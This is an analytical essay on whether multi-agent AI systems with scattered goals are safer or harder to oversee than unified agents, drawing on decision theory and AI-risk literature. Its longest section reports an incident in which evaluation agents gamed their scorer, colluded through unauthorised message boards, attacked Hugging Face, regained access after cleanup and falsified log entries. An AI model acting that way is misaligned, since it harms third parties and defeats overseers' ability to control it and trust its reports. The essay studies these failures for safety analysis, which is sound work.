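# Whether incoherent AI composites are harder to predict, correct and hold accountable than unified agents

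## Composite systems, unified agents and four meanings of "incoherent"

A composite AI system consists of several models, agents or software services that affect people through their joint output. A borrower may see a single chat window while one model reads her documents, another estimates the risk of lending to her and a third drafts the reply. Much of the writing on AI risk is instead about unified agents, whose behaviour across situations fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. The standard story of catastrophe depends on such an agent. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, retells it in an essay. The owner of a paperclip company tells a very powerful AI to maximise production, and the AI, which never wavers from the task, overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that clever machines will be so single-minded.

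People disagree about whether it would be good for an AI system to lack a single goal. Some writers think this makes catastrophe less likely, since no one plan drives the whole system. Others reply that harm then comes erratically, that an inspector finds no objective to examine, and that responsibility spreads over so many parts and people that nobody answers for the result. The question is whether an incoherent composite or a unified agent is easier to predict, inspect and correct, and which leaves someone to answer for the harm it does. Answering it requires a definite meaning of "incoherent", which writers currently use for at least four different things.

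### A loan service with four agents

A company that lends to small businesses might run its service with four AI agents. The marketing agent writes offers and sends them to likely borrowers. The credit-scoring agent reads an applicant's accounts and estimates the chance of default. The compliance agent checks each proposed loan against lending law and the company's own rules. The fourth is an orchestrator, a component that divides a task among other components. It receives each application, sends it to the credit-scoring and compliance agents, collects their answers and issues a decision.

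The example is fictional and somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked to online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They found that organisations seldom connect agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts several workers and gives them sub-tasks to do in parallel. Some customer-facing services had a router that passed the query to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time.

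Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it works in a loop. A large language model (a program trained on text that produces text in reply to instructions) plans a step towards its task, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats the process. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A fixed formula that turns six numbers into a credit score is therefore not an agent, though it can still be a component, meaning any one model, agent or service inside a composite. The loan company's credit-scoring agent qualifies because it can detect that a bank statement is missing, request it and redo the estimate.

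"Goal" can mean two things here. In a thin sense, the marketing agent's goal is whatever its instructions state, such as finding sound borrowers. In the sense that matters for predicting what a system will do, a goal is an outcome that explains its behaviour across many situations, including ones nobody thought of when writing the instructions. If the marketing agent's offers keep drifting towards whatever draws the most replies, from sound and unsound borrowers alike, then getting replies explains its behaviour better than the stated goal does. Neither sense requires an inner life. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them, and "goal" can be used in the same way.

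An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. All four agents in the loan service have the same principal, the lender. If a borrower has his own agent fill in the application, the connected system gains an agent that has a different principal and that the lender does not govern, even though nobody at the lender decided to add it.

### Four senses of the word

Decision theorists use "incoherent" for preferences that conflict, usually in a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a job offer in which you prefer contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges you for each swap until you are back to your original contract and have lost $60, and the dean can then repeat the cycle. According to Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced the example in 1955 with a Mr. S. who has to choose among professorships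 of different rank and salary. One objection is that someone with a little foresight may see where the trades lead and decline the first one. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tries to block this objection with a modified version of the case. So somebody could exploit a system with cyclic preferences, but the cycle doesn't guarantee that this will happen. Conflicting preferences also differ from missing ones, where a system ranks neither of two options above the other. Some researchers hope to use missing preferences to make systems easier to shut down.

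"Incoherent" can also mean that a system has scattered goals, so that no single goal explains what it does across tasks. Sohl-Dickstein uses this sense when he distinguishes an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one whose actions serve no consistent goal. Whether a system meets this description depends on how complicated a goal the observer may write down. Every record of behaviour fits some goal if the goal can have enough clauses, such as "approve bakers on Mondays, refuse them on Tuesdays, unless it rains". This sense is therefore useful only if the goal must be short enough to tell an observer something about cases that have not come up yet. How scattered a system's goals are is a matter of degree, and reasonable people can disagree about the degree.

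A system can also be incoherent in the sense that its behavior varies from run to run. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the credit-scoring agent, given the same application thirty times, might approve it nineteen times and refuse it eleven. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this. They repeatedly asked AI models the same questions, in most experiments at least thirty times each, and defined error-incoherence as the share of a system's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Because it is a share, it doesn't measure how often a system errs. A credit-scoring agent that wrongly refuses every café owner, every time, has an error-incoherence of zero on those files, while an agent that errs once in ten thousand runs, on no particular file, scores near the maximum.

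Finally, the components of a system may pursue different ends. Suppose the lender has tuned the marketing agent to raise the number of completed applications and the compliance agent to keep doubtful loans off the books. Each agent behaves the same way every day, and one short goal describes it well. A café owner gets an offer on Monday, a refusal on Tuesday and, because the marketing agent's records now show an incomplete application, a warmer offer on Wednesday. "Divided components" is a fair name for this. The conflicting components can also be one person at different times. In the online discussion of *The Hot Mess of AI*, one participant described a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, though the record shows plainly that it never lasts.

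### How the senses run together

Writers on AI risk often treat these as one property. In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein reports a small survey in which six scientists sorted sixty entities, including animals, famous people, companies and machine learning models, by how coherent they are. He told the raters he was asking one question in several ways: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better), how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a hot mess that undermines itself. The raters' orderings differed greatly, whereas a separate group that had sorted the same entities by intelligence largely agreed. Sohl-Dickstein warns that the coherence raters may have read the question in different ways.

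They had good reason to, because it was more than one question. The first two phrasings suggest something that wants one well-defined thing. By that standard, a thermostat is a more coherent agent than Google, as a commenter on the critical 2026 essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out. The last phrasing is about parts that push in different directions. A company with many aims could count as incoherent under the first two phrasings but coherent under the last.

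*The Hot Mess of AI* has the same problem in a more technical form. Hägele and colleagues start with incoherence as scattered goals, contrasting an AI that systematically pursues an unintended goal with one whose actions further no goal at all. They then measure run-to-run variation. Their conclusion returns to goals, saying that advanced systems on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways that do not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. The measurements alone do not support the claim about goals, because a credit-scoring agent can aim steadily at accurate estimates and miss in a different direction each time. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme produced the paper, combines three properties in its own post about the work, where incoherence means behaviour that is unpredictable, self-undermining and without a consistent objective. A system can have any one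 of these properties without the other two.

Critics noticed this quickly. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the paper of equivocation and points out that, by the paper's definition, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer is extremely coherent. One of the paper's researchers replied underneath that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The researcher also listed two other notions that the experiments had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single long transcript resemble each other. The term for the measured quantity then changed from "incoherence" in the ICLR conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* to "error-incoherence" in the later text. The new term is an improvement, but the paper's conclusion is still as broad as before.

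### Cases that pull the senses apart

A thermostat closes a switch when the room falls below 20 degrees and opens it when the room is warm again. It does this the same way every time, so it has no run-to-run variation, yet it has hardly any goal. One can say that it aims at 20 degrees, and the raters' question invites people to say so, but this tells us nothing that the wiring diagram doesn't. If the sensor is moved next to a radiator, the device will let the room freeze without any sign of trying another way to heat it. So if a loan service treats every file identically, we can't infer that it has a goal worth worrying about or trusting.

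The reverse case is a system with one clear goal and highly varied behavior. Another participant in the 2026 discussion noted that random choice is often the best choice. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock loses to anybody who notices, and the safest strategy is to pick each sign at random a third of the time. Thirty runs of the game will then produce three different moves, all explained by the goal of winning. The loan company may also have a use for randomness. If its compliance agent picks one file in twenty at random for a full audit, borrowers cannot learn which files will be audited. An outside tester who submits the same file repeatedly will see inconsistent treatment and may well report it as a defect.

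A committee can contradict itself even when each of its members is steady. Suppose the lender replaces its credit-scoring agent with three scoring models that vote. Company policy allows a loan only if the applicant's income is high enough (P) and her existing debts are low enough (Q). The models vote on P, on Q and on "P and Q".

| | P: income high enough | Q: debts low enough | P and Q: loan meets the policy |
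|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's row is logically consistent. Each model will also give the same answers tomorrow, and all of them serve the same end. The bottom row is contradictory, because the service finds that her income is sufficient and her debts are low enough, but also that she does not meet a policy that requires exactly those two things. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves an impossibility theorem showing that no systematic mechanism solves aggregation problems of this kind in general.

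*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) calculates how often the contradiction occurs under various assumptions about the members' judgments. In the smallest case, three models each have four consistent ways to judge P and Q, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The majority contradicts itself only if one model accepts both propositions, another accepts P alone and another accepts Q alone, which can happen in six ways. If all 64 combinations are equally likely, the panel contradicts itself in slightly over 9 per cent of cases. This figure is not a forecast for real panels, because real scoring models share data and methods.

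The lender can avoid the contradiction by having the panel vote only on P and on Q and letting the orchestrator combine the results. The service is then consistent, but it approves a loan that two of its three models would refuse. Alternatively, the panel can vote only on whether to approve the loan. The service then refuses it, but no particular reason for refusing has majority support, so the decision would be hard to explain to the applicant.

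Preferences behave the same way. Suppose one model ranks three loan products as fixed rate, variable rate, interest-only; a second ranks them variable, interest-only, fixed; and a third ranks them interest-only, fixed, variable. Two of the three models then prefer fixed to variable, two prefer variable to interest-only, and two prefer interest-only to fixed. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it gives the panel the same kind of cycle that the dean exploited, although no model on the panel has one.

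People illustrate the remaining case, in which an agent has scattered goals. A good surgeon may also sing in a choir, restore old boats and sit on a school board. She does each of these reliably, and she wouldn't pay for a series of trades that left her where she started. Still, no single goal explains her week, except one as empty as "doing what she cares about". In the discussion of the Hot Mess paper, one commenter argued that this is normal for capable people, who take up new projects as they come along without needing them to fit the old ones. If that is right, scattered goals are not a sign of poor functioning, and a system that has them may pursue each one with complete competence.

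### Relative and absolute coherence

The same commenter, writing under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, proposes a distinction that resolves much of the disagreement. "Relative coherence" is how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together at all. When relative coherence is low, the parts are out of step and a modest reshuffle would recover lost value. The commenter's first example is Google, which was probably more coherent in the relative sense when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more today. The second is an infant, which has perhaps five possible actions and directs them rather well towards being fed and falling asleep, while the adult it grows into leaves many opportunities unused.

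Learning can also lower relative coherence. A student who crams a textbook gets better at mathematics, in that she can solve the exercises at the end of the chapter. But she has not connected the new theorems to the rest of what she knows, and she would not recognise a new problem that required them.

Suppose a lender's only clerk handles 40 applications a month and could handle 42 with better habits. The four-agent service handles 5,000, and could handle 9,000 with a better rule for passing files between the agents. The service achieves 56 per cent of what is possible with the same means, compared with the clerk's 95 per cent, but it still handles far more applications. Sohl-Dickstein allows for this in his essay, where he writes that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability times the fraction that it applies coherently. If the total grows faster than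 the fraction shrinks, the entity becomes both less coherent and more effective. People who argue that incoherence is safer usually consider only the fraction, which leaves an obvious gap in their argument.

The commenter also counts opportunities for arbitrage as a sign of low relative coherence, which links the idea back to the money pump. Suppose the marketing agent pays brokers £50 for each referral, while the orchestrator sells refused applicants' details to brokers for £30. A broker can buy a refused applicant's details for £30, refer her back for £50, wait for the refusal and start again. Neither agent has cyclic preferences, and each sticks to its price, but the company loses £20 a round because nobody compared the two prices. Dividing the work has given the company a conflict that neither agent has on its own, and a small rearrangement, one shared price list, would remove it.

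### A composite need not be incoherent

"Composite" describes how a system is put together, and "incoherent" describes how it behaves. Firms and public offices are evidence that a system can have many parts without having many purposes, although people often expect the two to go together. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that organisations may be more coherent than the people in them, since internal rules can direct many individuals towards a goal that none of them would pursue so steadily alone. He concludes that work on large AI systems should perhaps concentrate on getting many models to work together. It is hard to dispute that organisations could be more coherent than their members, but the evidence that they are is thin. It comes from the same survey, whose raters were comparing companies with sea creatures and, as Sohl-Dickstein says, may not have known how.

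Disagreement between components does not settle whether a composite is coherent either. Organisations have long separated duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues recommend doing the same with AI agents. In the loan service, the marketing agent seeks borrowers and the compliance agent turns some of them away. If the orchestrator treats every refusal as final, this is a division of labour, because the lender's purpose of making sound, legal loans explains both agents' tasks and a fixed rule decides what happens when they conflict. If the orchestrator instead responds to a refusal by rewording the application and resubmitting it, up to ten times, until the compliance agent lets it through, no single purpose explains what the service does, even though the agents and their instructions are unchanged. Whether a composite is coherent can therefore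 depend entirely on the rule that joins its components, which nobody would find by examining each component separately.

Composites can also fail in ways that involve no incoherence in any of the four senses. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes on an employee's request for a trip to Sydney as a plain sentence and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes, as is usually true, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so the company buys a business-class seat from the wrong city. Both agents were working towards the same trip. The error arose in the handoff, and the remedy is a form that blocks the booking until someone enters the departure airport.

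A single model can be as incoherent as a composite system. If one model did all four jobs of the loan service under one long instruction, it might still approve a file in the morning and refuse the same file in the afternoon. Sohl-Dickstein observed that when the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that depended on small details of the wording and on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Counting a system's parts is not straightforward. An operator can start many instances of one model from the same specification, each with its own task and its own record of past events, and Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a distinct agent. A hundred running copies of one model are therefore a composite, though possibly a very uniform one.

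A composite can therefore be a unified agent. If one stable set of goals fits what the loan service does, across products and across months, then the service meets the definition, however many programs it contains. Comparing "incoherent composites" with "unified agents" changes both structure and coherence at once, so any comparison of the two on prediction, inspection, correction and accountability has to separate the effects of each. Suppose an investigator cannot reconstruct why the service refused a loan. If the reason is that the records sit with four suppliers, the difficulty comes from the composite structure and would remain even if all four agents served one purpose perfectly. If the reason is that the credit-scoring agent gives a different answer each time she reruns the file, the difficulty comes from incoherence, and merging the four agents into one model would not help her.

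## Whether scattered goals make catastrophe less likely

The argument that scattered goals make an AI system safer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst outcomes, such as people losing control of their future for good, come about only through a long and concerted pursuit of a harmful end.
2. A system with scattered goals does not sustain such a pursuit.
3. A system with scattered goals is therefore less likely to produce the worst outcomes.

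The paperclip story shows why premise 1 appeals to people. An AI trying to overthrow governments has to gather money and machines, hide what it is doing and repair its plan each time somebody interferes. It will fail if it drops the project after a week.

Only scattered goals are at issue here, not variation from run to run.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument that scattered goals make catastrophe less likely draws heavily on *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He expects developers to automate research and engineering task by task, producing a large collection of AI services that can together do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including building new services. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A service that designs bridges, for example, delivers a design and stops, and its task doesn't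 require power over next year's events. Drexler also argues that a system of such services is not equivalent to a single agent maximising a utility function, even if some of the services are agents.

In Drexler's proposal, safety comes from the limits on each service. A collection of limited services could still serve its owner coherently, so this isn't quite an argument from incoherence. The proposal does require the services to stay separate. Drexler thinks developers can prevent them from colluding, for instance by making them differ from one another and restricting what they can communicate.

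In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions a different step in the argument for catastrophe. She accepts that economic pressure will favour AI systems with some goal-directedness, because businesses want software that gets things done. But a good booking agent may need far less of it than the zealous, unlimited kind that would make almost any mistaken goal disastrous. People who expect catastrophe often use "goal-directedness" for both.

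Grace also doubts that an incoherent system will make itself coherent. The usual reason to expect this is that the threat of a money pump gives the system a motive to repair cyclic preferences. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still cyclic, because apples beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges equal pears, and pears beat apples. A system can keep making sensible local repairs like this without getting any closer to having a single goal.

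Drexler and Grace argue that advanced AI need not be single-minded. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, goes further and proposes that as an entity becomes smarter, its behaviour tends to become more inconsistent and even self-sabotaging. He argues that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behaviour, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He concludes that building very capable AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal.

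Sohl-Dickstein's main evidence is a small survey of scientists. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, calls the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusion significantly. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* summarized the essay more harshly: a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently; stronger agents are less coherent; so weaker agents are safe from stronger ones. That argument fails because humans have exterminated many species, and Sohl-Dickstein himself describes humans as both the smartest creatures on the planet and a hot mess. The summary is unfair to him, since he claimed only that one kind of disaster is unlikely, but it does identify the assumption that most needs defending, that serious harm requires coherence at all.

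### Capability can grow faster than coherence shrinks

Even if the trend is real, it doesn't follow that smarter systems are less able to pursue a harmful goal. What matters is Sohl-Dickstein's product of total capability and the fraction applied coherently, or effective capability for short. Suppose a system's total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.2:

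| | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Later system | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |

The later system is much less coherent but four times as effective. If coherence kept falling by three fifths with every tenfold gain in capability, effective capability would still quadruple each time. The later system would be less effective than the earlier one only if its coherent fraction were below 0.05. In general, effective capability falls only when coherence shrinks by a larger factor than capability grows.

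No one has shown that scattered goals make catastrophe less likely. The raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked entities by coherence, so their answers don't show how large the differences are. If they placed a dog above a company, we cannot tell whether the company is half as coherent as the dog or a hundredth as coherent. It also isn't clear what units coherence would be measured in.

Scattering can still delay a catastrophe. Suppose some harmful project takes 15 units of effective capability, and the later system spreads its 100 units evenly over ten unrelated goals. Each goal gets 10 units, which is too few for the project, whereas a unified agent with the same 100 units could complete it. The protection ends when total capability reaches 150 units, which takes about seven months if capability doubles every year. These numbers are invented, but any fixed degree of scattering stops protecting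 once total capability grows enough.

The remaining capability, which serves no coherent purpose, rose from 5 units to 80. It does nothing for the objective, but it may still affect people near the system. A trading firm whose programs buy and sell at cross purposes loses money, but its orders still move the market for everyone else.

Jakub would ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of whether it is coherent. Too much influence will kill people, he writes, if it is directed at an outcome they are unable to choose. This is a useful correction, since influence is what affects bystanders. But whether influence is directed at an outcome depends partly on coherence. Influence that pushes in many directions at once may partly cancel, and how much cancels depends on how the system's goals relate to each other.

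### Disasters that nobody plans

According to Premise 1, the worst outcomes require a long, concerted pursuit of a harmful end. Some of the more careful accounts of AI catastrophe involve no such pursuit, or at least no one carrying it out.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a catastrophe in a "multipolar" world, where there are many powerful actors and none is in charge. In his story, companies begin to automate their management. The automated firms make decisions faster than firms run by people, so competitors have to follow. Before long, these companies trade mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. People find it increasingly hard to judge whether the growth is good for them. By the time they agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too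 closely tied to everyone's basic needs to shut down. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, gradually run out.

No company in the story set out to kill anyone. Critch calls what drives the story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. If any one company were replaced with a more considerate one, a competitor would take its business.

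*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control slowly, as a side effect of many separate decisions that may have quite different aims. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks, and people lose the leverage it gave them. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to wage-earners, and the firms can use their wealth to influence the rules they operate under.

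A defender of the safety argument can reasonably reply to Critch that each company in his story pursues production steadily for years, and that "more production" also describes the web as a whole fairly well. If so, the web is a unified agent by the definition used here, and a long, concerted pursuit killed its victims, even though nobody planned it. This reply preserves premise 1 but undermines premise 2. If a system of many companies with many owners and products can sustain a single pursuit, we can't infer from the variety of a system's parts that the whole is harmless.

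The reply works less well against *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the economy as a whole need not be pursuing any goal. The cod fishery on the Grand Banks off Newfoundland is a small, real example of the same pattern. The crews wanted good catches and had good reason to want the cod to last, but the stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

Both AI accounts are scenarios, so they can show that premise 1 has exceptions, but not how likely those exceptions are. They do suggest that the premise is plausible for harms that people notice and resist, but weak for harms that people recognise late or profit from along the way. A thief who has to get past guards needs a plan, and has to change it when the guards change theirs. The fishing crews needed no plan, because nobody stopped them in time and each crew gained from continuing to fish.

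The argument that scattered goals make catastrophe less likely also weakens as the gap in capability widens. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* compares humanity's position beside advanced AI with that of an ant colony, whose views on how things should be will not matter for long. If a developer builds a car park over the colony, the ants are no better off because the developer quarrels with the architect, keeps changing the design or goes bankrupt before finishing. Coherence matters most in contests between near equals, where a muddled opponent can lose. Scattered goals do not determine how long people and AI systems will be near equals in the relevant respects, because that depends on capability.

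### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Premise 2, that a system with scattered goals does not sustain a concerted pursuit, could fail in three ways. Competition can push the parts of a composite towards one goal, as in Critch's story. One component can take control of the others and use them for its own goals. Agents with separate tasks can also take up a common project on their own, as happened in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

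OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a very difficult cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment on its own task, which was to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a short string of data as proof. Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack compromised parts of the company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

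#### How separate tasks became one project

Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task could not be done as intended, and it used its first message to ask for ideas.

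An agent stuck on one piece of software had no stake in another agent's software. But all the stuck agents faced the same automated scorer, and a general way of fooling it would help every one of them, so finding one became their common project. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Many turned to Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked.

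A plan can hurt a third party even if it doesn't make sense. The agents expected the scorer to make a check that OpenAI's version didn't make, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. OpenAI says all this effort didn't improve their score.

Different goals can require the same means, and this is the important point for the safety argument. If one obstacle stands in the way of most of a system's goals, even a correct count of those goals is a poor guide to how many projects the system will pursue.

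METR used AI tools to sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven seemed interested in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Forty-four were exploring opportunistically, 25 were doing a task assigned by another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It also observed that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would serve their objective and hoped to find something interesting.

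OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last bears most directly on premise 2. One agent stopped because its instructions did not cover unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. Another wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

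#### How coherent the group was

The agents seem to have worked more like a volunteer project with a few dominant organisers than the sprawling hierarchy under one boss that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes. One agent did roughly fit the description of a boss. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, whose budget was running low, and organised several large lines of work. But METR estimates that it issued only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

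The agents often coordinated poorly. They set up rules for holding and vetoing actions and sometimes followed them with surprising care, but at other times they ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's files. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action that nobody wanted, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

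Even so, OpenAI's technical account reports that the agents went from a foothold on one machine at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In the terms used above, the coherent fraction was modest but the total was large. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because individual agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. It is less sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group did not find the general trick it was looking for during the period METR examined.

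The effort also outlasted the agents that began it. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected internal service in early July, it wiped an earlier message board, though its senior responders had not understood what the board was. Agents had a new one within days. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. This complicates Drexler's picture of services that do a bounded job and stop, because each of these agents stopped but left notes that later agents could find.

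#### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to be recruited, as premise 2 predicts. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and took no part, and OpenAI mentions several that walked away. Others refused particular steps. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

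METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. It found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human or anyone else outside the group what was happening, and none of those agents did.

We also don't know whether the coalition would have held together, because the record ends too early. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but could not establish the cause. Without that interruption, the group might still have broken up within a week, which would give premise 2 some support.

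#### How far the case carries

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released. A defender of the safety argument can fairly say that such a group never had scattered goals. Its members had the same training, much the same dispositions and the same kind of reward in view, and working on separate assignments did not give them different underlying goals.

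METR noticed that agents understood each other's cryptic messages almost immediately, possibly because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers might be slower to understand and trust each other's messages. OpenAI had also trained the research model for persistence and collaboration, and it later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in rare cases. The incident is therefore good evidence that giving copies of one model separate tasks does not stop them from communicating. It is much weaker evidence about mixed composites, such as a loan service whose agents come from four suppliers. Drexler's proposal for preventing collusion called for systems that differ and cannot communicate freely, but in this incident the systems were very similar and the barrier to communication failed.

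The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it gave some agents far more computation than its customers can buy. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the same sort of task came with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI designed that test, ran it on its own models, and describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report. I would not rely on the exact factor, but a large effect is believable.

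#### Three days to attack, nine to trace

The intrusion began on 11 July and was over by 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. The next day OpenAI found credentials among its agents' files that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face. It thus learned that the attackers were its own agents nine days after the attack began.

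There had been earlier signs. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The records were not entirely reliable either. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, METR found entries that misrepresented what an agent had run. All the cases it saw were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but if they refer to the same ones, METR's is more convincing, because it gives a count and describes an altered entry. However, the transcripts were so long that METR's investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the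 two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

These dates matter for premise 1, which requires a long pursuit. How long it must last depends on how quickly people respond. If people take nine days to find out whose agents are attacking, a coalition that falls apart after three has had enough time to do its harm. Scattered goals protect people by making harmful projects short-lived, so they protect less when people respond slowly.

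### A narrower claim about kinds of harm

A weaker version of the safety argument survives these objections. Of two systems with equal total capability, the one with scattered goals is less likely to carry through a harmful project that people notice and resist, because someone or something has to keep repairing such a project. This argument does not cover accidents, short bursts of concerted harm or the slow displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The first two may well become more common when no single purpose constrains a system's parts.

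The claim that scattered goals make catastrophe less likely depends on three conditions. First, the capability the system puts toward any one harmful goal must stay below what that goal requires, which gets harder to guarantee as the system's total capability grows. Second, the parts must not have both a shared reason to cooperate and a way to do so. Third, people must respond before the system can achieve the harmful goal.

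Someone who cares most about avoiding outcomes from which humanity cannot recover may gladly accept many accidents in exchange for a lower chance of a sustained takeover. That preference is reasonable if the accidents stay small, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they will, since the size of an accident depends on what the system controls.

If the narrower claim is right, the lender in the loan service example should expect wrongful refusals, contradictory offers and an occasional expensive week, but a long campaign against it or its customers is unlikely. The claim is strongest when the four agents come from different suppliers and exchange only completed forms. If the lender replaced all four with copies of one model to save money and gave them a shared notepad, their job descriptions would still conflict. But the lender would have much less reason to expect the agents to act independently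 if all four were failing the same monthly performance review.

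## Predicting a system from its goal or from its past runs

An observer can predict what an AI system will do by reasoning from its goal or by counting what it did in earlier runs. Reasoning from a goal works only if the system has a fairly stable goal and the observer knows it. Counting works even if the system has no goal, but it takes many runs and is a poor guide to new situations.

### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

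The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a system from its goals the "intentional stance". The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and believe in its position, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants. For example, people who play against a chess computer expect it to take an undefended queen, even when they know nothing about its code.

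Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out that a novice watching Garry Kasparov play a club player can confidently predict that Kasparov will win, but can't predict his moves. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as Kasparov does.

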